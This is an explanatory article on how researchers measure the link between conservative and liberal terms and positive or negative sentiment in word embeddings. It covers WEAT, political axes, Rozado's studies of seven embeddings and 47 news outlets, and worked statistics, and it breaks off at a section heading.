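# Conservative and Liberal Terms and Sentiment in Word Embeddings and Language Models

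## How the link between political words and sentiment is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, so the closeness of two vectors is a rough measure of how close the words are in meaning. Researchers have also used embeddings to study the attitudes expressed in texts, by checking whether the words for a group of people are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words.

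Most of that research has dealt with gender and race. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) examined politics among other topics and found that, in seven widely used embeddings, words for conservatives lay closer to negative words and words for liberals lay closer to positive ones. "Liberal" here means left of centre, as it does in the United States. How much such a finding means depends on how the measurement works.

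### Word embeddings

In the 1950s, several linguists proposed that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who doesn't know the word can guess that it names a leafy green vegetable after seeing it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, words that also appear near *spinach* and *chard*.

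Counting makes the idea precise. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, *pie* occurs 442 times near *cherry*, 60 times near *strawberry* and 5 times near *digital*, while *data* occurs 8 times near *cherry*, never near *strawberry* and 1,683 times near *digital*. Each word's row of counts is already a vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

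cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For the five context words with counts above zero in the textbook's table (*computer*, *data*, *result*, *pie* and *sugar*), the cosine similarity is 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and 0.02 for *cherry* and *digital*. Dividing by the lengths removes most of the effect of word frequency, so it matters little that *cherry* appears in the text more often than *strawberry*.

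Raw counts make very long vectors, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary and zeros nearly everywhere. The program word2vec, which researchers at Google introduced in 2013, learns short ones, typically with 300 entries. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe its "skip-gram" version. The program moves through the text and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts its neighbours as well as possible. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the word at the centre and v′ for when it is a neighbour, and the predicted probability of a neighbour grows with the dot product of the two:

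p(neighbour | word) = exp(v′ · v) / (the sum of the same expression over every word in the vocabulary)

That sum is slow to compute when the vocabulary runs to hundreds of thousands of words, so the program can instead learn the easier task of telling a word's true neighbours from a few words drawn at random. Each time *conservative* occurs near *senator*, training moves the vector for *conservative* slightly towards the neighbour vector of *senator* and away from those of the random words. Two words that occur near the same words are moved in similar directions, so their vectors converge, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example of *doctor* and *lawyer*, which get nearby vectors if both appear near *work* and *office*, even if no text mentions them together. An embedding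 can therefore place *conservative* near an insult that no writer in the corpus applied to conservatives.

Two other programs, GloVe and fastText, get similar results by different methods. GloVe fits its vectors to co-occurrence statistics for the whole body of text, and fastText adds up vectors for fragments of a word's spelling, which helps with rare words. All three programs produce static embeddings, which give *liberal* the same vector whether the text is about a liberal senator or a liberal helping of gravy. Static embeddings were most popular between 2013 and 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest. Current embedding models are neural networks that turn a whole sentence or document into one vector, so they represent the two uses of *liberal* differently.

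### Sentiment lexicons

The measurement also needs a list of words that people have marked as good or bad. Psychologists call a word's pleasantness its valence, and some lists score it on a scale. In one list that Jurafsky and Martin quote, *courageous* scores 8.0 and *heartbreak* 2.5. Many sentiment lexicons, including the Harvard General Inquirer, which dates from the 1960s, have only two labels, positive and negative. The General Inquirer has 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words, according to the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*. Some words have separate entries for different senses, such as *fun*, which is positive as enjoyment and negative in "making fun". Rozado kept the label of the most common sense, which left 3,623 distinct words.

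In the older method, researchers count how often words from a list appear in a text. Stoltz and Taylor (2020), in *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings*, argue that counts suit either-or questions better than questions of degree, and that embeddings can measure degree. In an association test, the researcher takes several thousand words of known valence from a lexicon and examines where these words lie in relation to the political words in the embedding space, without scoring any text.

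Labeling words only as positive or negative is imprecise, though. Rozado points out that lexicons often mark both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative. The first invites sympathy and the second invites blame, so a group whose words lie near negative vocabulary could appear in the underlying text as a victim or as a villain.

### The first association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. On average, people are faster to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse, and psychologists use the difference in reaction times to measure the strength of an association. The paper replaces reaction time with cosine similarity between word vectors.

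Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). For a single target word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the test statistic compares the two target sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

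To get a p-value, the researcher pools the target words, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal sets, and finds how often the statistic is larger than it was for the original sets. The effect size is the mean association of the words in X minus the mean for those in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words.

The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50 in a GloVe embedding, with 25 words in each set, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with 32 people. Caliskan and colleagues recovered every association they tested, including some that involved race, gender and age, but none of their tests concerned politics.

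Sources disagree somewhat on how to read these effect sizes. GESIS Methods Hub's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial for social scientists, treats them like Cohen's d, a standard measure in psychology for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Caliskan and colleagues themselves warn that their figures can't be interpreted in the same way as those from people, since the "subjects" are words. The formulas also differ. WEAT divides by the spread of both target sets combined, which includes the gap between them, so the effect size can never exceed 2. Cohen's d in its usual form divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit.

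### The political axis

Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to place any word on a scale such as poor to rich. They used a known property of embeddings, which is that subtracting the vector for *poor* from the vector for *rich* gives a direction that corresponds roughly to affluence. Other pairs, such as *affluence* and *poverty*, give much the same direction, and averaging several pairs gives a steadier direction than any one pair. A word's position along that direction is called its projection.

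The 2018 preprint of *The Geometry of Culture* contains a political axis of this kind, which is the average of five differences between word vectors: *liberal* minus *conservative*, *liberals* minus *conservatives*, *Democrat* minus *Republican*, *Democrats* minus *Republicans*, and *Democratic* minus *Republican*. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, *Prius* and *latte* fell on the liberal side and *pickup* and *rancher* on the conservative side.

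To test how well such axes match what people think, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to rate 59 everyday items by gender, and the ratings correlated at 0.88 with the projections in the Google News embedding. For class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 across four embeddings. They ran no such survey for politics, but the political axis in the Google News embedding separated well-known Democrats from well-known Republicans almost without error. This is good evidence that an embedding holds information about party, but weaker evidence about ideology, because three of the five word pairs in the axis are party names.

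Rozado combined an axis of this type with the sentiment lexicon. In outline, his procedure runs as follows.

1. Scale every word vector to length 1. Average the vectors of the words for conservatives and scale the result to length 1 again. This is the conservative pole, c.
2. Do the same with the words for liberals to get the liberal pole, l.
3. Subtract one pole from the other, l − c, and scale the difference to length 1. This is the political axis, which points from conservative to liberal.
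4. Project each sentiment word s onto the axis by taking the dot product of the two. As both have length 1, the projection equals their cosine similarity.
5. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the projections and the labels, +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones.

A correlation above zero means that positive words tend to lie further towards the liberal end than negative words do, and a correlation below zero means the opposite. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the values, so a few words with extreme projections cannot dominate the result.

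The subtraction in step 3 is the most important part of the method. Political opposites such as *liberal* and *conservative* have similar vectors because both appear near words like *party*, *voter* and *senator*. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share and leaves what distinguishes them.

It also shows why the axis method and WEAT are at bottom the same measurement. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and so

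s · l − s · c = s · (l − c)

The left side of the equation is the WEAT approach, which compares the word's similarity to liberals with its similarity to conservatives. The right side is the axis approach without its final scaling, which multiplies all projections by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The two approaches are related in the same way for whole sets of words. If x, y, a and b now stand for the average vectors of the four WEAT sets, the WEAT statistic divided by the number of words in X equals (x − y) · (a − b). With liberal words in X and conservative words in Y, x − y is a political axis, and the formula gives the same result if the sentiment words and the political words are swapped.

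Unlike WEAT, Rozado scales each pole to length 1 before subtracting, which tilts the axis slightly when one pole's words are more scattered than the other's. He also summarises the results with a rank correlation, while WEAT uses a difference of means. He describes the two approaches as algebraically similar and says he chose the axis because it is easy to interpret.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example illustrates the procedure. Let the conservative pole c be (0.6, 0.8) and the liberal pole l be (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.96, so they are close, as political opposites tend to be. The difference l − c is (0.2, −0.2), with length 0.283, and scaling it to length 1 gives the axis (0.707, −0.707). The four words in the lexicon are *kind* (0.9, 0.436), *honest* (0.85, 0.527), *corrupt* (0.75, 0.661) and *cruel* (0.5, 0.866).

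| Word | Label | Cosine with liberal pole | Cosine with conservative pole | Difference | Projection on axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | +1 | 0.9816 | 0.8888 | 0.0928 | 0.328 |
| honest | +1 | 0.9962 | 0.9316 | 0.0646 | 0.228 |
| corrupt | −1 | 0.9966 | 0.9788 | 0.0178 | 0.063 |
| cruel | −1 | 0.9196 | 0.9928 | −0.0732 | −0.259 |

Each projection is the difference in the preceding column divided by 0.283, as in the algebra above. *Corrupt* is a negative word, yet it lies slightly nearer to the liberal pole than to the conservative one. The correlation ignores which pole a word is nearer to and depends only on whether negative words lie further towards the conservative end than positive words do. A statement that negative words "lie closer to conservatives" therefore means that they lie closer than positive words do.

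From lowest to highest, the projections of *cruel*, *corrupt*, *honest* and *kind* rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tied labels each get the average of the ranks they occupy, a convention that *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives with the formula. The two negative words therefore both get 1.5, and the two positive words both get 3.5. Subtracting the mean rank of 2.5 gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the projections and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the labels. The products of the matching values sum to 4, and the squares sum to 5 for the projections and 4 for the labels. The correlation is 4 / √(5 × 4), or 0.89.

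### Why a perfect result falls short of 1

The correlation in the example is 0.89 even though the projections separate the groups perfectly, with every positive word above every negative word. It cannot reach 1 because words within each group have different projections (*kind* differs from *honest*, and *corrupt* from *cruel*) but the same label. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) makes the general point that with discrete data the coefficient usually cannot reach −1 or 1, and its raw value may mislead.

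For a long lexicon in which a share p of the words is positive, the highest possible correlation is approximately √(3p(1 − p)). This maximum is about 0.87 when the positive and negative groups are equal in size. It is 0.86 for the General Inquirer, which has 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words, but only 0.69 for a list with four negative words for every positive one. Correlations from lexicons with very different proportions are therefore not directly comparable.

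The ceiling also makes the coefficient easier to interpret. Each positive word can be paired with each negative word. In some of these pairs the positive word lies nearer the liberal end, and in the others the negative word does. If no two projections are equal, the correlation is the difference between the first share and the second, multiplied by the ceiling. If *honest* and *corrupt* changed places in the example, the positive word would lie nearer the liberal end in three of the four pairs, and the correlation would drop from 0.89 to 0.45. In a long lexicon with equal groups, a correlation of 0.2 means that the positive word lies nearer the liberal end in about 62 pairs out of 100, and a correlation of 0.5 means about 79 out of 100. With no association, the figure would be 50.

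## Seven ready-made embeddings tested with seventeen sentiment lexicons

Rozado tested seven embeddings that companies and universities had already put online. In each one, he measured how far positive words lie towards the liberal end of a political axis. Developers routinely built such embeddings into larger systems, including some that profiled people on social networks. All seven are static embeddings, so his figures may not apply to the embedding models that have replaced them.

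### The embeddings

The seven embeddings differ in the program that produced them and the text used to train them. Text lengths are given in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

| Program | Training text | Tokens (billions) | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 100 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and Gigaword (newswire) | 6 | 0.47 |
| GloVe | Twitter | 27 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl (web pages), smaller version | 42 | 0.49 |
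| GloVe | Common Crawl, larger version | 840 | 0.49 |
| fastText | Common Crawl | 600 | 0.57 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, UMBC web text and news | 16 | 0.58 |

The quality score is the average of nine standard tests. Some compare the similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings of the words' similarity, and others measure how well the embedding completes analogies. The Twitter embedding did worst. On SimLex-999, one of the similarity tests, it scored 0.15, while the other six embeddings scored between 0.39 and 0.46. An odd result from the Twitter embedding therefore deserves less weight than the same result from one of the others.

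The seven embeddings also draw on overlapping sources. Three were trained on Common Crawl, and two partly on Wikipedia.

### Checks on the method

Before turning to groups of people, Rozado tried the procedure on four axes where hardly anyone would dispute which end is good: death to life, disease to health, dictatorship to democracy, and malevolent to respectable historical figures. He projected the Harvard General Inquirer lexicon onto each axis in the Google News embedding. Positive words tended towards life, health, democracy and the respectable figures, and the correlations were significant on all four axes.

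So the method finds a difference in valence where there clearly is one. The four axes cannot show how large a correlation appears on an axis whose two ends are equally good, which is the more useful comparison for politics.

He also checked whether axes in the Google News embedding reflect facts about the world. An occupation's position on a gender axis correlated strongly with the share of its workers who are women. Its position on a political axis correlated only mildly with the ratio of Democratic to Republican campaign donations from its members. The political axis therefore carries real information but is less accurate than the gender axis.

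### The political axes and their words

Rozado's 2019 preprint lists six political axes. Each one sets a different kind of conservative word against its liberal counterpart.

| Axis | Conservative pole includes | Liberal pole includes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ideology | *conservatives*, *rightwinger* | *liberals*, *leftwinger* |
| Party affiliation | *republicans*, *Republican Party* | *democrats*, *Democratic Party* |
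| Presidential candidates | Donald Trump, Mitt Romney | Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama |
| Abstract ideologies | *conservatism*, *neoconservatism* | *liberalism*, *progressivism* |
| Extreme ideologies | *extreme right*, *far right* | *extreme left*, *far left* |
| Influential personalities | 20 well-known conservatives | 20 well-known liberals |

The 40 personalities come from a list of leading American liberals and conservatives in the British newspaper *The Telegraph*. The conservatives include Sarah Palin, Rush Limbaugh, Newt Gingrich, Mike Pence and John McCain. The liberals include Nancy Pelosi, Al Gore, Oprah Winfrey, John Kerry and Sonia Sotomayor. Each person is listed by full name and by surname alone. If an embedding has no entry for the full name, only the surname can be used, and *Bush*, *Gates*, *Gore* and *Frank* have other meanings or are shared with other famous people.

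Seven of the 20 liberals on the lists are women, compared with one of the 20 conservatives (Palin). In most of the embeddings, positive words lie nearer to female words than to male ones, so this axis may partly reflect gender as well as politics. The effect is probably small, because Rozado found almost no such tendency for lists of men's and women's first names in five of the seven embeddings.

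### Results by embedding

In the published paper, Rozado describes the association of conservatives with negative words and liberals with positive ones as pervasive across all seven embeddings in the main test, which used the General Inquirer. The preprint's tables show that this association depends a good deal on the axis. The tables use Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the values themselves, while the published paper uses Spearman's. Rozado reports similar outcomes with either, but individual figures may differ a little between the two versions.

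Rozado gives the following correlations for the short WEAT list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. A positive number means that pleasant words tend to lie closer to the liberal pole than unpleasant ones. The preprint rounds some of the negative values to one decimal place.

| Axis | word2vec, Google News | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Twitter | GloVe, smaller Crawl | GloVe, larger Crawl | fastText, Crawl | fastText, Wikipedia | Mean |
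|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ideology | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Party affiliation | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Presidential candidates | −0.17 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Abstract ideologies | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Extreme ideologies | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
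| Influential personalities | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

With only 50 words, chance quite often produces correlations of up to about 0.28. Of the 42 values in the table, 22 are larger than that, and in all 22 the pleasant words are on the liberal side. None of the negative values is close to the threshold.

The personal ideology axis gives the steadiest result, positive in every embedding and above 0.3 in six of them. The mean for presidential candidates is only 0.04, and only the two fastText embeddings place pleasant words clearly nearer to the Democrats. This is surprising because the figure for influential personalities is 0.34, and Obama, Hillary Clinton and Romney are on both lists. The result evidently depends heavily on which other politicians the researcher includes.

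Results for the axis of abstract ideologies also vary across embeddings. The effect is close to zero in the GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia and Twitter, but strong in word2vec and both fastText embeddings. The results remain uneven with the longer General Inquirer list, for which the preprint reports negative values in two of the GloVe embeddings. The description "all seven embeddings" is therefore fair for words such as *liberals* and *conservatives*, but not for every way of building a political axis.

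For other groups in the study, tested with the same 50 words, the mean correlation was 0.81 on an axis from ugly to beautiful, 0.69 from poor to rich and 0.36 from old to young. It was −0.53 from Christian to Muslim and −0.34 from European-American to African-American first names, so unpleasant words lay nearer to the Muslim and African-American ends of those axes. The correlation for personal ideology, 0.38, is about as strong as the well-known result for names and less than half as strong as the one for beauty.

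### Results by lexicon

The General Inquirer may have peculiarities of its own, so Rozado repeated the tests with 16 more lexicons. Some are general lists from sentiment research, such as VADER, whose words people rated with social media in mind. Others are narrow, such as lists of adjectives for intelligent and dull people that he took from a thesaurus website.

For two of the political axes, the preprint gives these correlations, averaged over the seven embeddings.

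| Lexicon | Words | Extreme ideologies | Influential personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 50 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Harvard General Inquirer | 3,623 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VADER | 7,062 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | 5,555 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Opinion Lexicon | 6,786 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AFINN | 2,477 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Character traits | 762 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Personality adjectives | 197 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
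| Happy and sad | 122 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Nice and mean | 228 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Intelligent and dull | 75 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Virtue and vice | 1,277 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Affiliation and hostility | 1,176 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Cooperation and conflict | 294 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Gain and loss of enlightenment | 151 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gain and loss in transactions | 197 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Positive and negative feeling | 261 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

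All 34 values are positive, so the direction of the result does not depend on one word list, though its size varies. The five large general lists, with more than 2,000 words each, give values between 0.17 and 0.26. The highest values come from short lists about people's characters, especially the list of 75 words for intelligent and dull.

The mean correlations are 0.25 for extreme ideologies and 0.29 for personalities when every lexicon counts equally, but fall to 0.20 and 0.23 when lexicons are weighted by length. Correlations this small indicate a tendency across thousands of words, with many exceptions.

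The 17 lexicons are not fully independent. Seven of them, including the main one, are categories of the General Inquirer. Together they have about 30,300 entries but only about 15,600 distinct words, so the average word appears in nearly two lexicons. Some of the agreement between lexicons comes from counting the same words more than once.

On a few axes outside politics, the choice of lexicon changed the result. With nearly all the lexicons, positive words were closer to women than to men, but the WEAT list showed no difference. On the axis from religious to non-religious people, the WEAT list showed a slight association of religion with unpleasant words, while most of the other lists showed the opposite. Rozado attributes these differences to the small size of the WEAT list and recommends longer ones.

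Although the General Inquirer is long, it showed no overall association for common nouns that refer to African-Americans, whereas many of the other lexicons showed a very slight negative one. He concludes that even a long list is incomplete.

### What the average correlations say about politics

Rozado reports an average correlation of 0.77 between embeddings and 0.84 between lexicons. These figures measure how similar the whole pattern of results is from one embedding or lexicon to the next, not how strongly politics and sentiment are linked.

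The calculation for embeddings uses one result from each embedding for every axis in the study (21 axes in the preprint). The researcher correlates the two sets of results for every pair of embeddings, then averages the correlations. The average is high if the axes with large results in one embedding also have large results in the others.

Beauty and wealth have strongly positive results everywhere, and the Christian-to-Muslim axis has a strongly negative one. These extremes raise the correlation between two embeddings even when the embeddings differ on the political axes. The average correlation between two embeddings, calculated from the WEAT figures in Rozado's preprint, is 0.81 over all 21 axes but only about 0.35 over the six political axes.

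There are only six values, and the political results lie closer together than those for beauty and religion, which by itself lowers the correlation. Even so, the general average does not measure agreement about politics. The embeddings mostly show positive words leaning towards liberals, but they are much less consistent in which political words show this most.

Rozado reads the high average as a sign that the same associations occur in many kinds of text and that the embeddings pick them up independently. The preprint's correlations between individual embeddings complicate this reading. The GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and newswire has a correlation of 0.86 with the GloVe embedding trained on Twitter, but only 0.65 with the fastText embedding trained partly on Wikipedia. If the training text alone determined the results, one would expect the two embeddings that share Wikipedia as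 a source to correlate more strongly.

Other pairs fit his reading better. Word2vec trained on Google News agrees closely with both fastText embeddings, at about 0.9, despite different training texts. The program and the text probably both affect how closely embeddings agree, but we can't separate their effects here because the seven embeddings differ in program, text and size at once.

### Removing words from the poles

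Researchers choose pole words by judgment, and Rozado accepts that this is a reasonable criticism of his method. He first responds that adding or removing one related word should barely change the direction of the axis. For example, the sum of the vectors for *beautiful* and *handsome* points in nearly the same direction as the sum for *beautiful*, *handsome* and *pretty*.

He tested this by removing a random 25% of the words in the poles, rebuilding the axis from the rest and measuring its correlation with sentiment again. He did this 500 times, then repeated the process with 50% and 75% of the words removed. With a quarter of the words gone, the average correlations were almost the same as with the full poles. With half or three quarters gone, they often shrank somewhat but rarely changed sign. The correlations barely changed for the axes with the longest word lists, such as those built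 from 200 male and 200 female first names.

This is good evidence that the average result does not depend on one or two odd words. However, the published bars average over 500 runs and seven embeddings, so single runs could vary widely in both directions without changing the mean. Someone who plans to use one short list in one embedding needs to know how much single runs vary.

The test also deletes words without adding new ones, so an axis built from *conservatives* and *rightwinger* remains an axis about people with right-wing views. It cannot show how the results would have differed if the researcher had chosen party names, doctrines or politicians to represent the same political divide. Comparing the six political axes comes closer to answering that. Their mean WEAT correlations range from 0.04 to 0.38, so the choice of concept matters more than the choice among near-synonyms.

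### Suffering or bad character

To find out whether the negative words near conservatives describe victims or villains, Rozado took 3,872 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and made an axis from each, for instance from *unintelligent* to *intelligent*. He then computed each axis's cosine similarity with the axis of personal ideology. A high value means that one antonym lies toward the conservative end and the other toward the liberal end. A pair unrelated to ideology should score near zero.

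He looked at the 30 antonym pairs that aligned best. The conservative side included words such as *intolerant*, *stingy*, *uneducated*, *narrowminded*, *prejudiced* and *violent*, and the liberal side included *tolerant*, *generous*, *compassionate*, *cooperative* and *dignified*. These words describe how people behave and think, and hardly any concern suffering, so he concludes that the embeddings associate conservatives with bad character rather than misfortune.

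In a further test, he took the 100 best-aligned pairs and kept only words that the General Inquirer also labels as positive or negative. In all seven embeddings, the negative words again fell mostly on the conservative side. He left *progressive* out of the chart because its extreme position distorted the scale.

That outlier suggests that some of the best-aligned pairs may lead the ranking because of what the labels mean, regardless of what writers think of the people. *Progressive* is practically another name for a liberal, and *liberal* can mean generous or broad-minded. The ranking also includes only the extremes. Its one hundred pairs are under 3% of the total, and they cannot show what the weaker associations that make up most of the correlation are like.

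The lexicons provide a separate check on Rozado's reading. If the negative words near conservatives were mainly about misery, the list of happy and sad words should give strong results. It gives 0.13 for extreme ideologies, the lowest value of any lexicon on that axis, and 0.23 for personalities. The lists of personality adjectives and of intelligent and dull words give values between 0.36 and 0.54. These results support Rozado's reading, although the lists are short and the list of positive and negative feelings gives fairly high values, 0.31 and 0.35.

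### In what sense the result is a bias

With some reservation, Rozado calls the association a bias. Researchers had applied the word to any unequal association between groups, even one that reflects a fact, such as the small number of women in engineering. He argues that these results also count as bias by that standard, because the embeddings do not associate positive and negative words equally with conservatives and liberals.

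In the 2019 preprint, Rozado considers whether conservatives might on average really have worse characters than liberals, or men than women. He sets the question aside because, under the prevailing definition, an unequal result would be a bias either way. An association test of this kind cannot settle the question, because its input is text, and what people write about a group depends on who writes and what they choose to write about, as well as on the group.

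He is uneasy about such a broad term. He thinks a model that reproduces a true statistical difference should have a different name from one that harms a group because it gets the facts wrong. He also doubts that his own findings belong together, since the dislike of old age may have quite different causes from the associations with Muslims or conservatives.

### The survey of earlier research

On 26 April 2019, Rozado searched four databases of research papers for work on bias in word embeddings and found 28 papers whose abstracts clearly dealt with it. He classified them based on their titles, abstracts and introductions. Gender came up in 26 and race or ethnicity in 15. About a tenth mentioned age or religion, and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Of the 26 papers on gender, 19 described bias against women, and none considered bias against men.

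The survey would miss a political test that appeared only in the body of a paper. *The Geometry of Culture*, by Kozlowski and colleagues, is on his list, and its preprint contains a political axis. But they did not test that axis for sentiment, so the preprint does not contradict his claim that nobody had reported an ideological bias in embeddings.

Rozado suggests that nobody had looked because the field may have a blind spot. Most of the researchers work at universities or trained there, and Democrats far outnumber Republicans in most departments at elite American institutions. He cites research finding that liberals are especially alert to discrimination against women and minorities, and that scientists' political leanings affect which questions they choose. In the preprint, he more bluntly describes a research community that avoids "unfashionable regions" of its subject.

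In the published paper, he gives reasons to doubt this explanation. A liberal academy ought to have taken an interest in bias against religious minorities, yet the papers had largely neglected that too. Embeddings also capture gender far more sharply than politics or class, which made gender easier to study. Researchers may also have followed the first influential papers, which were about gender. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it records researchers' topics but not their motives. He says he is almost certainly biased himself and recommends that people with opposing views work on such questions together.

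Rozado published his code, lexicons and pole words, and a public deposit, *Data from* (2020), lists the seven embeddings and where to download them, so anyone can rerun the tests with other words. He later used word embeddings to study the sentiment around political terms in news articles.

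## Embeddings trained on different news outlets, encyclopaedias and online communities

Rozado's test of seven ready-made embeddings could not separate the effect of the training text from that of the program. Researchers can distinguish the two by training a separate embedding on each of several sources, such as a left-leaning newspaper and a right-leaning one. They train every embedding with the same program and settings, and measure the association with the same pole words and sentiment lexicon. If the association changes markedly between embeddings, the difference must come from the text.

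Researchers measure associations between words within each embedding, then compare the results across embeddings. They cannot compare the vectors directly, because training starts from random numbers and the first entry of a vector means something different in each training run. Most of these studies train word2vec, a 2013 program that produces static embeddings, though researchers have since also traced political content from training text into large language models.

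*Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings* (Knoche, Popović and colleagues, 2019) applied embeddings to politically slanted wikis. *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* (2021) trained one embedding on left-wing texts and another on right-wing texts to find slanted vocabulary. *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings* (Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews, 2020) trained Republican and Democratic embeddings on tweets from 576 accounts of presidential candidates and members of Congress. The ten words nearest to *immigrant* included *aliens*, *arrested* and *murder* in the Republican embedding, and *refugees*, *undocumented* and *indefinitely* in the Democratic one.

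Sources also differ in size, which can distort comparisons. Gordon and colleagues measured how strongly the vocabulary of six groups of politicians aligns with an axis built from 20 partisan word pairs. Republican presidential candidates scored by far the highest, 0.97, which the researchers attribute to Donald Trump's tweets. But that group had only 3,821 tweets, compared with about 65,000 to 495,000 for each of the others. With so little text, word2vec often gives unrelated words similar vectors, so the high score may have little to do with Trump's tweets.

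### Forty-seven American news outlets

The largest study of this kind, *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* (Rozado and al-Gharbi, 2021), covers 27 million news and opinion articles from 1975 to 2019, drawn from 47 outlets popular in the United States. Rozado and al-Gharbi took the list of outlets from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news media in five categories from left to right. For the main comparison, they trained one embedding per outlet on articles from 2015 to 2019, more than 10 million across all outlets.

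They built six political axes in each embedding.

| Axis | Conservative pole | Liberal pole |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ideology | *conservative*, *right-winger*, *right-leaning* | *liberal*, *left-winger*, *left-leaning* |
| Party affiliation | *Republican*, *Republicans*, *Republican Party* | *Democrat*, *Democrats*, *Democratic Party* |
| Presidents | Republican presidents since the Second World War | Democratic presidents since the Second World War |
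| Senators | Republican senators in March 2020 | Democratic senators in March 2020 |
| Journalists | 35 on the right, such as Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson | 35 on the left, such as Rachel Maddow and Paul Krugman |
| Public figures | Leading conservatives listed by *The Telegraph* | Leading liberals listed by *The Telegraph* |

The last axis uses the same newspaper lists as Rozado's earlier study, but without anyone who appears on another axis. This removes the overlap between politicians and public figures.

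A correlation above zero means that positive words lie further towards the liberal end. Correlations tended to be above zero for left-leaning outlets and below zero for right-leaning ones, so outlets on each side tended to associate positive words with their own side and negative words with the other. Outlets that AllSides rates as centrist usually had weaker positive correlations.

The association in each outlet correlated substantially with the AllSides ratings on all six axes, and Rozado and al-Gharbi report that the correlations were generally above 0.7. That is strong for a measure that uses only word positions. The axes share no names but rank the outlets similarly, so one unusual politician or ambiguous label is unlikely to explain the result.

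They tried 19 sentiment lexicons and based the main results on a list of 526 personality traits because it matched the human ratings slightly better than the rest. Choosing it this way makes the match look a little better than it is. The effect is probably small because the other 18 lexicons gave similar results, but the lexicons share many words, so those results are not fully independent checks.

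The ratings are an imperfect measure. Rozado and al-Gharbi cite an experiment in which people judged the same news coverage differently depending on whether it was labelled CNN or Fox. An embedding does not use such labels, so its agreement with the ratings suggests that outlets' reputations rest partly on their language. This agreement does not show that the middle of the AllSides scale is politically neutral.

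For the same reason, the mild lean of the centrist outlets is hard to interpret. Centrist journalists may favour liberals somewhat, or they may have reported more bad news about conservatives in those five years. The favourable everyday meaning of *liberal* could also push every outlet in the same direction on the axis of ideological labels, but not on the axes made from people's names.

### Readership

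Rozado and al-Gharbi also asked which associations reach more people. They took the five most visited outlets in each of the five AllSides categories and weighted each outlet's association by its monthly website visits. On most axes, the weighted average leaned towards liberals.

The statistical support for this is weak. None of the six axes gave a significant result on its own, and combining the six tests gave a p-value of 0.075. Only a test that pooled every measurement was significant, with a p-value of 0.002. That test treats 150 measurements as independent, which matches 25 outlets measured on six axes each. An outlet that favours liberals on one axis usually does so on the others, so the effective number of independent observations is much closer to 25, and the p-value is too low. Website visits also miss people who get their news from television.

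### Character, quotation and the word "illegal"

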